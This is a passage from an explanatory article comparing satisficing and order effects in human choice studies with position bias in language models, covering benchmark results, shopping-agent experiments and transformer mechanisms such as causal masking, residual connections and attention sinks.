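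Reutskaja and colleagues attribute this to where people look first, combined with a search that often ends before they have seen everything. This bias does not require an aspiration level, since a person who starts in the middle and takes the best of the first five snacks they see will also favour the middle. Earlier research they cite found that looking at an item for longer can affect how people value it, so position could influence choice even without early stopping.

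### Why the two studies disagree

In both experiments, people left options unexamined and did fairly well with the ones they had examined. The disagreement is about why they stopped.

Time pressure is probably part of the answer. A student choosing a snack had three seconds and risked losing $3 for a late answer, so elapsed time was bound to matter. In the experiment with sums, participants submitted an answer before the two minutes were up in 91% of rounds. It also takes much longer to work out a sum than to recognise a chocolate bar, and people have less reason to settle for the first acceptable item when looking at another takes a third of a second.

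The studies also tested different versions of satisficing. Reutskaja and colleagues looked for an abrupt change at a fixed level, while Caplin and colleagues allowed some error around it. But that error is too small to reconcile the results. With a standard deviation of $1, a participant holding a sum $2 above the aspiration level should stop about 98% of the time, far above the 50% ceiling for snacks.

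The studies also differ in that the eye tracker recorded looks at rejected snacks, while the selections did not show which sums participants had examined and rejected. Caplin and colleagues might therefore have found weaker support for satisficing if they had seen everything their participants examined. On the evidence available, satisficing describes the choices among sums reasonably well and the rapid choices among snacks poorly.

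Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, examines book purchases using a company's records of 152,000 users' web browsing. If buyers were satisficing over prices, they should have bought from the last shop they visited, unless they had visited every shop, and a good price should have made them more likely to stop. Some buyers went back to an earlier shop, and the prices they had seen did not affect whether they continued searching. Both results fit better with people deciding in advance how many shops to visit. Dean cautions that the data have little statistical power. The researchers also had to estimate the prices at shops where a person did not buy.

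### How survey researchers came to satisficing

Survey researchers had found order effects long before these experiments, but the results were inconsistent. Some studies found that people favoured the first answers offered (primacy), others that they favoured the last (recency), and many found no effect. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed a theory of when each should occur.

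Krosnick and Alwin predicted primacy for written lists, and satisficing was only one of their reasons. A respondent loses almost nothing by giving an acceptable answer instead of the best one, so many should take the first acceptable answer they read. But Krosnick and Alwin also argued that early options set a standard against which people judge later ones, and that people think harder about early options because their minds are less cluttered. Both of these effects could occur even if respondents read the whole list.

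They tested the prediction with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable for a child to have. About two-thirds of respondents saw the standard list, and the rest saw it in reverse order. The table shows selection rates for three of the qualities that moved furthest on the list or whose selection rates changed most.

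| Quality | Place on standard card | Chosen | Place on reversed card | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |

Qualities near the middle of the card changed much less. The effect was generally stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. Krosnick and Alwin took this as support for satisficing, since a full comparison would take these respondents more effort. The people who received the standard card were better educated than the other group, but Krosnick and Alwin argued that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

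The results are clear evidence of primacy, but weaker evidence of early stopping. Almost half of the people with the reversed card chose honesty, which was eleventh on the list, so unless they started at the bottom, they had read most of the options. People who find a question difficult may also give later options less thought without stopping at an acceptable one.

### Recency in spoken questions

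Krosnick and Alwin predicted a recency effect instead when an interviewer reads the options aloud. The second option interrupts a respondent's thoughts about the first, and the longest pause usually comes after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory.

Krosnick developed the theory further in 1991. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) summarise it in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, attributing order effects to "weak satisficing". The respondent still interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgement and reports an answer, but looks mainly for reasons to agree with each option and tends to stop at the first acceptable one. This should happen more often when the question is difficult or when the respondent has less ability or motivation to answer carefully.

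Satisficing can therefore produce either primacy or recency, depending on where a person starts. The theory assumes that someone reading a card begins at the top and that someone listening to an interviewer begins with the last option heard. It is testable because it specifies these starting points in advance. If researchers could choose the starting point after seeing the results, the theory would fit either effect.

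Holbrook and colleagues tested the prediction for spoken questions on 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two possible answers, and a random half of the respondents heard them in the opposite order. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, primacy in only 1.8%, and neither in the remaining 79%. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last.

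The recency effect was stronger for questions that were harder to understand and for those asked after many others. It averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those with at least some college education. Age made no significant difference, although Holbrook and colleagues had expected larger effects among older respondents.

Recency was also weaker for questions that seemed complete before the interviewer had read any of the options than for questions that began with words such as "Which of the following". An example of the first kind is "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some people form an answer during the pause after the first sentence and then listen for an option that matches it. This would favour the first option and could cancel out the recency effect among other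 respondents. They acknowledge that people may satisfice just as much on these questions as on others, so the absence of an order effect doesn't rule out satisficing.

Primacy with written options and recency with spoken ones have another explanation that does not involve a stopping rule. *Measurement: Aging and the Psychology of Self-Report* attributes the pattern to how much people think about each option. Readers think about the options in the order given, while listeners often work backwards from the last one. An option that brings supporting thoughts to mind benefits from being considered early. Someone who considered every option, but gave more thought to those they considered first, could therefore show the same order effects as a satisficer.

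Holbrook and colleagues also analysed recordings of 71 telephone interviews to measure how long interviewers paused. No respondent interrupted to answer before hearing all the options. If these people stopped early, they stopped considering options they had already heard, and a recording cannot show when they stopped.

The economists had the advantage of recording part of the search. The sequence of selections counted against the idea that people had read every sum and made random errors, and the eye movements showed that people stopped looking at snacks in a way that satisficing did not predict. When Caplin and Dean analysed an experiment that recorded only final choices, they could not test for satisficing or estimate anyone's aspiration level.

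## What order effects do language models show?

Most reordering experiments with language models also record only the final choice. But they show which list positions the models favour, and early stopping can explain some of these patterns better than others.

As calculated earlier, a satisficer that reads shuffled lists from the top with a fixed aspiration level never chooses a later slot more often than an earlier one. The last slot can be an exception if the satisficer defaults to it when no option is acceptable.

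| Pattern | Where choices concentrate | What first-acceptable stopping needs to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Early places | Several acceptable options and reading from the top |
| Recency | Late places | Reading from the bottom, or taking the last option when none is acceptable |
| Weak middle | Both ends | Reading from the top and taking the last option when none is acceptable |
| Column preference | One column of a grid | An inspection order that starts with that column |
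| Label preference | One label, such as "C", wherever it appears | An inspection order that follows the labels instead of the places |

### Separating letters from places

Multiple-choice options usually have letters, so the second option is also option B. A model that picks B too often might be biased toward the second position or toward the letter B. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models to find out which.

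They began by moving the correct answer to the same place in every question of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Original order | Correct answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
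| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

A satisficer should do worse as the correct answer moves down, because more wrong answers come before it and one of them may seem good enough. The scores of llama-30B fit this prediction, but those of gpt-3.5-turbo rise until the correct answer reaches C. Taking the last option when nothing is acceptable could raise falcon-inst-40B's score at D, but it would not explain why the model also did much better at C than at A.

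Zheng and colleagues then shuffled the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A model that favoured certain positions would then no longer favour any letter. In another experiment, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an answer.

To measure the imbalance, they calculated how often a model was right when the correct answer was A, when it was B, and so on, and took the standard deviation of these percentages. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Its preference was therefore mostly a label bias. A satisficer reading down the list would ignore the letters, so early stopping could explain the result only if the model instead inspected certain letters first, wherever they appeared.

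Other models still showed a position bias after the option letters were removed. In llama-30B it was pronounced but much smaller than the original imbalance, so the letters accounted for much of the imbalance in the scores that looked most like early stopping. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out in these models.

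Removing the letters also changes the task. With the open-source models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters, and accuracy usually fell. This change of method may explain some of the difference between results with and without letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) raised the related concern that earlier studies had looked only at the first token of the model's response. It compared first-token results with models' full written answers, and argued that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than the earlier tests implied.

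Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, which treats the model's answer as a product of two factors:

P(label chosen) ∝ preference for the label × belief in the option beside it.

They estimate the preference by rotating the options in a small sample of questions, then divide it out. The preference can include position bias as well as label bias, but the method assumes that the preference stays the same however the options are arranged. Satisficing violates this assumption. In the earlier five-option example, with an aspiration level of 6, the satisficer takes B in second place if E comes first but not if A does, so no fixed weight on second place can reproduce both choices.

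### Current models on questions with one right answer

The strongest models now show little sensitivity to order on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answers to 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 97.9% and 98.8%, and shuffling changed each model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. These results don't rule out satisficing, because a satisficer that accepted only the right answer to each question would do equally well.

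Small models were less stable. Shuffling changed their results on 25% to 30% of the questions, though about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* attributes this to random variation, but position bias could produce the same balance. If the correct answers are evenly spread across positions before and after shuffling, a model that favours the first position gains on some questions and loses on others. Repeating the questions in the same order would show how much of the change was random.

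*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moved the correct answer between positions, as Zheng and colleagues had done, and tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 without their built-in reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced position bias in almost all of them. In 2023, the same phrase had reduced gpt-3.5-turbo's imbalance on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5. If models had worked through the options in writing and stopped at the first plausible one, the order effect should have persisted or grown. The large reduction in the newer models suggests that they did not usually do this on MMLU, but it does not rule it out for questions with several good answers.

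Examples in the prompt can also change position bias. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, five examples that gave answers without reasoning increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, but only marginally affected GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

Some studies still cannot separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D. They may have been avoiding the letter or the last position. A satisficer reading from the top would also choose D least often.

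Models also underuse D when they write questions rather than answer them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Nearly all of them put it at D too rarely. Llama models often put it at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B. Without the letters, the models put the correct answer first more often. A shortage of D answers can therefore arise without early stopping, because a model writing a question is not searching a list for an acceptable option.

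Position bias also appears when options have no letter labels. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, on lists of options separated by commas. Most were more accurate when the correct option came first than last. One reward model, based on the older model DeBERTa, had an extremely strong bias in the opposite direction.

### Questions with several defensible answers

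Early stopping should matter more when several options are acceptable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between courses of action in scenarios about nuclear escalation and arms control, and randomised the order of the options in each run. A model unaffected by order would choose the option in each position equally often. The table gives the results for one set of questions with two options and another with three.

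| Options | Model | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claude | 45.3% | 54.7% | – |
| 2 | Gemini | 50.1% | 49.9% | – |
| 2 | GPT | 38.2% | 61.8% | – |
| 3 | Claude | 31.9% | 31.7% | 36.4% |
| 3 | Gemini | 33.6% | 32.5% | 33.9% |
| 3 | GPT | 27.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |

The GPT model showed recency. With two options, a satisficer that took the last option whenever it found nothing acceptable could produce this result. With three options, GPT also chose the second position more often than the first, which a top-down satisficer with a fixed standard never does under random ordering. To explain this by satisficing, one would have to assume that GPT read the options in another order or lowered its standard as it went.

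The preferences also varied with the questions. On another two-option set, all three models were within 0.3 percentage points of an even split. In the table, Claude leaned towards the last option, but on a five-option set it leaned slightly towards the first, choosing it 22.1% of the time.

None of these results shows a clear weak middle. The main evidence for one comes from a different task, finding information in a long prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, cites earlier work in which accuracy differed by 15 to 25 percentage points between the first and middle positions. A satisficer choosing from a list could produce a weak middle if it sometimes found nothing acceptable and took the last option. But a model looking for one fact in a long prompt may fail to retrieve it from the middle without using any standard or stopping rule.

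### Shopping from a grid

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to study how models choose products. The model sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and picks one to buy. They generated 500 scenarios in each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. For each scenario they shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so a product's position carried no information about its quality.

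They analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each product j a score U<sub>j</sub> based on its row, column, price and other features. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(U<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(U<sub>k</sub>).

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score. The model was therefore e<sup>1.224</sup>, or 3.4, times as likely to choose that product as an identical one directly below it. The next table applies the published estimates to eight identical products. Without position effects, each place would receive 12.5% of choices, and the top row would receive 50% in total.

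| Model | Top row, column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 58.5% |

All three models favoured the top row, which early stopping could explain, but their column preferences are harder to explain. A satisficer who reads each row from left to right should choose the top-left product most often. GPT-4.1 did, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose it less often than any other product in the top row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third column. Claude and Gemini could have inspected the columns in another order, but the choices provide no independent evidence that they did.

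Another ACES experiment gives more direct evidence about stopping. Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. A satisficer that found the ordinary price acceptable would take the first product it saw, so it would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time if that product was equally likely to be in any position. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheaper product in 0.5% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.0% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%.

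When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 15.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. These rates are also well below 87.5%. A satisficer could match them only with a standard that only the better product met, which would be hard to set without looking at the others. The models therefore seem to have compared the products, at least when a single feature distinguished them. The prompt encouraged this with instructions to examine the whole screenshot and explain how each product performed.

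### The same products in a text list

To check whether the position effects came from how the models processed screenshots, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a numbered text list and no images. The effects remained, but some took a different shape.

For eight identical products, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that it would choose the first about 30% of the time, the second 16% and the eighth 4%, with a fairly steady decline in between. This is the pattern in ACES that most resembles early stopping, but a model that read every product and gave earlier ones a larger bonus could also produce it. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, but preferred the third and fifth to the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

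Telling the models to disregard position did not remove the effects in either format. Telling them that the buyer was also sensitive to price had a larger impact. On the webpage, it cut the top-row coefficient from 1.25 to 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.08 to 0.62 for GPT-4.1. Position bias and satisficing both predict a reduction, because a clearer criterion leaves fewer close decisions that position bias could change and may leave a satisficer with fewer acceptable products.

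### When a new version changes the preference

While Allouah and colleagues were working on the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Their estimates imply that, if the products were identical, the preview would choose from the top row 48% of the time and the release 64%. A very weak preference for the bottom row had become a preference for the top row. Gemini's preference for the top row also grew between August and late September 2025, while the other two models showed no significant change.

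This change is consistent with both satisficing and position bias, even if we expect a sensible decision rule to survive an update. The new version could be a satisficer that starts at the top where the old one started at the bottom, or a maximiser that gives a bonus to the top row. The direction of the change doesn't follow from either explanation, and both would also have been compatible with no change.

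An update also changes many things at once. For example, the brand of office lamp that Gemini chose most often differed between the preview and the new version. Comparing versions would be more informative if experimenters first measured which products each version would accept. If the new version accepted more products and still read the list from the top, satisficing would predict stronger primacy.

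### Five hotels in random order

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, tested twelve models, including the recent Claude Opus 4.8, on lists of five fictional hotels. They gave each model 3,024 lists, randomising each hotel's position in the list, price, guest rating and other features. Across all the models, hotels in positions two to five were recommended 2.1, 2.4, 3.6 and 3.7 percentage points less often than the hotel in first position. The first hotel therefore received about 22% of recommendations and the last about 19%.

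Baig and colleagues estimated that, on average, being listed first was worth $11.70 a night, compared with $126.40 for raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7. Most models were almost unaffected by position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 percentage points. If the twelve models were weighted equally, it would account for roughly three-quarters of the average effect. Random variation is unlikely to explain this preference, because Gemini 2.0 Flash always gave the same answer when Baig and colleagues repeated a list.

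In the main experiment, the models answered with a hotel's name, so a preference for particular letters could not have caused the effect. Baig and colleagues also planned to separate the effects of letter and position in a version with lettered hotels, but the models did not return the probabilities required for the analysis.

Even rare early stopping could produce the average pattern. Suppose a satisficer with two acceptable hotels made one choice in ten, and maximisers made the rest. The five places would receive 22%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18% of the choices, close to what Baig and colleagues found. A small bonus for early places would give similar figures. The models' explanations do not help decide between these possibilities, since at most 0.7% of the reasons in them mentioned a hotel's place in the list.

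## Why do language models favour early or late options?

A language model's design can give some parts of a prompt more influence than others, even before training. Training can then strengthen, weaken or reverse this tendency. So a model can favour early or late options without applying a standard or stopping its search early.

Most language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend partly on how well the tokens' contents match. In models that generate text, a causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. A residual connection adds the token's previous state to the result, so the layer updates that state instead of replacing it. Position encodings give the model information about where tokens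 are or how far apart they are. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final state of the last token in the prompt.

### How repeated averaging favours the start

Suppose a prompt has only five tokens, one for each option, in the order A-B-C-D-E. Suppose also that the model has no residual connections or position encodings, and that each token gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. After one layer, the last token is an average of all five options, so each has a 20% share.

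In the second layer, the last token again averages all five tokens, but most are now mixtures. The first still contains only A, the second is half A and half B, the third is one-third each of A, B and C, and so on. All five contain some of A, but only the last contains any of E. A's share of the last token rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 45.7%, and E's falls to 4%.

| Layers | A | B | C | D | E |
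|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 45.7% | 25.7% | 15.7% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 21.1% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

If B came first instead, B would have the largest share. This order effect arises even though the network has processed every option and has no standard for what is acceptable.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a more general version of this result. They treat the causal mask as a graph, with an arrow from one token to another whenever the second can attend to the first. Information travels along these arrows, one step per layer. If we trace a route backwards from the last token, each step leads to the same token or an earlier one, and a route that reaches the first token stays there. The usual formula for attention never sets a permitted weight to exactly zero, however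 uneven the weights are, so a route can reach the first token from any later one. As the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the tokens contain.

Position encodings can work against this, because many of them reduce attention between distant tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed one that multiplies attention by about e<sup>−m</sup> for each token of distance. After t layers, the tokens with the greatest influence are about t/(e<sup>m</sup> − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.5, that is about 15 tokens back after ten layers and 31 after twenty. With m = 1, it is about 6 after ten layers. Adding layers therefore moves the point of greatest influence towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger distance penalty moves it towards the end. RoPE, a common encoding that rotates the vectors used to calculate attention, has a similar but weaker effect.

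To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on an artificial task. Each network saw eight labelled items, followed by another item, and had to give the label of the matching item in the list. They then tested the networks on lists that contained the same item twice, and compared accuracy when the earlier copy had the correct label with accuracy when the later copy did. Adding layers consistently shifted the networks towards the earlier copy, whichever position encoding they used. Uneven answer positions in the training data can't explain this shift, because the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places during training.

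### A formula for influence

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived exactly how a token's influence depends on its position when every token gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to. Attention is roughly this even in an untrained network, because its random weights don't systematically favour any token.

Let x be a token's relative position in a very long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, its influence on the last token after H layers is

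ρ<sub>H</sub>(x) = (ln(1/x))<sup>H−1</sup> / (H − 1)!

The average over the whole prompt is 1, so a value of 2 means twice the average influence. With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere. With two layers, the last token averages over every position y in the prompt. Position y contains information from x only if y is at or after x, and x then has weight 1/y in y's average. Adding up these weights from x to 1 gives ∫ dy/y = ln(1/x).

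| Layers | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 2 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| H = 3 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 0.006 |

With two layers, a token one-tenth of the way through the prompt has about 22 times the influence of one nine-tenths of the way through. With three layers, the ratio is nearly 480.

However, x measures a token's place in the whole prompt, which may include long instructions as well as the list. If the options occupy only x = 0.5 to x = 0.6, two-layer influence falls from 0.69 at the first option to 0.51 at the last. The formula still gives the first option more influence, but the difference is much smaller than between the two ends of the prompt.

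### Why the end of the prompt also has influence

Residual connections preserve part of the last token's content. In the five-token example, suppose each layer keeps half of a token's previous state and takes the other half from the attention average. After two layers, the shares of A to E are 21.4%, 16.4%, 13.9%, 12.3% and 36.0%. E now has the largest share and A the second largest, so the middle tokens have the smallest shares.

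Chowdhury's formula for a network with residual connections has the same two parts. If α is the weight on attention in each layer, a share of (1 − α)<sup>H</sup> goes directly from the last token's original state to its final state. The remaining influence still declines from the start of the prompt to the end, so the recency effect is a spike at the last token alone. That token is often a punctuation or formatting mark that comes after the list, in which case the spike would not favour the last option.

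Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, by measuring how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 input positions would affect the final state. The measured ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking the theory predicted. Removing RoPE made almost no difference.

In the same model after ordinary training, the middle of the prompt still had weak influence, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. The spike at the end had also spread from a single token to the last 10% to 15% of the prompt, which could include the last options in a list. In this model, at least, the broad recency effect seems to have come from training.

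### How well the theory fits trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the broader pattern as the combined effect of three parts of the architecture. The causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. The balance between attention and the residual connection varies by layer, so they estimated it for each layer of the trained models.

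They then predicted how much each input token would influence the next-token prediction and compared this with measured influence. They measured influence as how strongly the probability of the model's predicted token responded to a small change in each input token. Ten models and three collections of text gave 30 comparisons. They scored the fit by the average distance influence would have to move along the prompt to turn the predicted pattern into the measured one, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the full length of the prompt.

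The theory's average distance was 0.09, with individual results ranging from 0.02 to 0.19. A version without residual connections, as in Wu and colleagues' theorem, averaged 0.62 because it put nearly all the influence on the first token. A version that gave attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer averaged 0.60.

Two further checks support the theory. In one, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence by blanking out one token at a time, and the average distance was 0.10. In the other, they weakened or strengthened the attention part of every layer by 20% in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence at the start and end of the prompt would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

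Chowdhury objects that this does not isolate the effect of the design, because the balance between attention and residual connections came from trained models. The objection has some force, because Herasimchyk and colleagues used this trained balance even in the half of the models where they removed all content from the attention calculation and kept only the mask and fixed distance penalties. They point out that Chowdhury's formula assumes uniform attention and the same balance in every layer, and so predicts a spike at the last token instead of the broad rise they measured. Chowdhury's theory explains the untrained design more clearly, while theirs fits trained models better.

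Measurements in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* seem to contradict the claim that deeper layers favour early tokens. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) estimated how much each position in a short text contributed to the prediction of the next word at each layer of four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. Recent positions contributed more in deeper layers, while the contribution of early positions peaked in the early layers and then levelled off. The patterns were almost identical when they scrambled the words, so the meaning of the text cannot have caused them.

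The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues trace information from the original tokens through a growing number of layers, while Rahimi and colleagues examine where the useful information is at a given layer. Since the model predicts from the last token's state, that information has to reach the last position eventually, even if it came from the first word. The last position can therefore contribute more in deeper layers even when early words strongly influence the prediction.

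### Attention sinks

Many transformers give the first position far more attention than its content seems to justify, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the sink arises in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In the layers studied, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position.

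Three parts of the model produce this effect together. In the first layer, a component that processes each token separately turns the encoding of position 1 into a few very large values. Later layers calculate attention by comparing a query from one token with a key from another. The queries include a constant term that matches those large values in the first token's key. Every later token therefore gives the first position a high score, whatever either token contains.

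The researchers tested this account by changing one part of the model at a time:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the constant term from the queries | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 1.7% |
| Erase the first token's content but keep its position | 56.1% |
| Disable the three key inputs that carry the large values | 36.7% |
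| Disable three random key inputs | 56.3% |

Erasing the first token's content barely changed the attention sink, but changing the token's position encoding nearly eliminated it. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the token's position rather than its content.

This explanation cannot hold for all transformers. Many have no constant term in their queries, some have no position encodings, and others lack the component that produces the large values, yet attention sinks occur in all three groups. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs produce sinks in different ways. They explain how GPT-2 produces a sink, but not why training leads to one.

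An attention sink would also poorly explain a preference for the first option. The sink is at the first token of the prompt, which usually belongs to the instructions. A model also does not necessarily choose the positions it attends to most, as the next section discusses.

### What a model can learn from answer positions

Training examples can teach a model where correct answers tend to be. If most correct answers are near the start or end of a list, a model that favours those positions will do better in training, even if it ignores some of the options.

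Wu and colleagues showed this in a second experiment with their artificial task. They trained two-layer networks on lists in which the correct item was always first or last, with equal probability. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst when the correct item was in the middle. A network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. Performance was not worst in the middle when the correct items were spread evenly across positions in training, or under the other uneven arrangements the researchers tried.

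This result and Chowdhury's finding that the middle is weak even before training can both be true. Chowdhury measured influence in a network with residual connections, while Wu and colleagues measured accuracy in attention-only networks. A network can still find an answer at a position that has little influence on its final state. The experiment shows that uneven answer positions can create a weak middle, but not that they did so in commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their training data.

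### Shuffling the options during training

In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) studied the effect of training on Laya, a publicly available model they did not build. An account named convaiinnovations released Laya on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Khan and Logesh fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, and named the resulting models Maya.

Laya is a decision model, like those Liu and colleagues tested, so it chooses in a single pass. It is built on an encoder, a type of transformer with no causal mask, so each token can draw on tokens both before and after it. The averaging argument for a bias towards early tokens therefore does not apply to it.

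The test had 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. A typical question was which department, such as billing or technical, should handle a customer's message. Khan and Logesh rotated the shorter lists and showed the 12-option lists in six random orders. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

| Model | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Accuracy, correct option first | Accuracy, correct option last |
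|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned without shuffling | 11.4% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffling | 7.2% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.9% |

Both fine-tuned models learned from the same 2,818 examples, so most of the improvement came from the extra training and not from shuffling. The correct answers in these examples were spread across positions even without shuffling. But if "billing" always comes first, a model can learn to associate messages about invoices with the first position instead of using the text of the option there, and shuffling prevents this.

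The benefit of shuffling is uncertain, because flip rates also varied when Khan and Logesh repeated the training with different random starting conditions. Four runs with shuffling had flip rates between 7.2% and 9.6%, with an average of 8.5%. Three runs without it had rates between 8.6% and 13.8%, with an average of 11.3%.

Shuffling had a clearer effect on how much accuracy varied with position. Khan and Logesh presented 270 questions with 12 options in 24 random orders each and compared accuracy across the 12 positions, after adjusting for question difficulty. The gap between the best and worst positions was 10.1 percentage points for Laya, 4.5 for the model trained without shuffling and 1.4 for the one trained with it. Only the 1.4-point gap was small enough to be due to chance. The model trained with shuffling still changed its answer on 10.7% of the questions, compared with 13.0% for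 the one trained without it and 35.2% for Laya. A model can therefore be equally accurate in every position and still give different answers when the order changes.

In another test, all the options had identical descriptions, so almost nothing but position distinguished them. With 12 options, Laya gave its most likely position 4.9 times the probability of its least likely. The ratio was 1.4 for the model trained without shuffling and 2.2 for the one trained with it. Shuffling had not removed position bias, and on this measure the model trained with it was more biased.

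These results come from one model family, tested on questions that another language model wrote and labelled. A second language model agreed with the labels on 94% to 99% of the questions it checked. Laya may also be unusually sensitive to order. On three of the question sets, the model that checked the labels changed its answer on at most 2.4% of questions when the order changed, while Laya changed its answer on 1.9% to 31.7%.

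### When a model scores all the options at once

Laya scores every option and picks the one with the highest score, as a maximiser would. It writes no text, so it cannot work through a list in its answer and stop at the first good option. If its answer changes with the order of the options, the scores must have changed. An option's score can depend on its position in the list, the options around it, or both.

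Laya was most likely to change its answer when its reported confidence was low. The flip rate was 54% in the least confident third of questions and 8% in the most confident third. We would expect this if the scores included a small bonus for certain positions, since a small bonus can only change close decisions. But low confidence can also mean that several options are plausible, and a satisficer's answer to such questions would also depend on the order.

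Laya's developers had already noticed its order sensitivity and written an alternative layout in which every option starts at the same position number and the encoder blocks attention between options. Khan and Logesh fine-tuned Laya with this layout on the same examples, again with shuffling. The flip rate fell to 0.5%, and average accuracy on these questions was 86.0%, almost the same as with the ordinary layout. Nearly all of the remaining order sensitivity therefore came from how the encoder handled positions and neighbouring options.

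### From a possible cause to an actual choice

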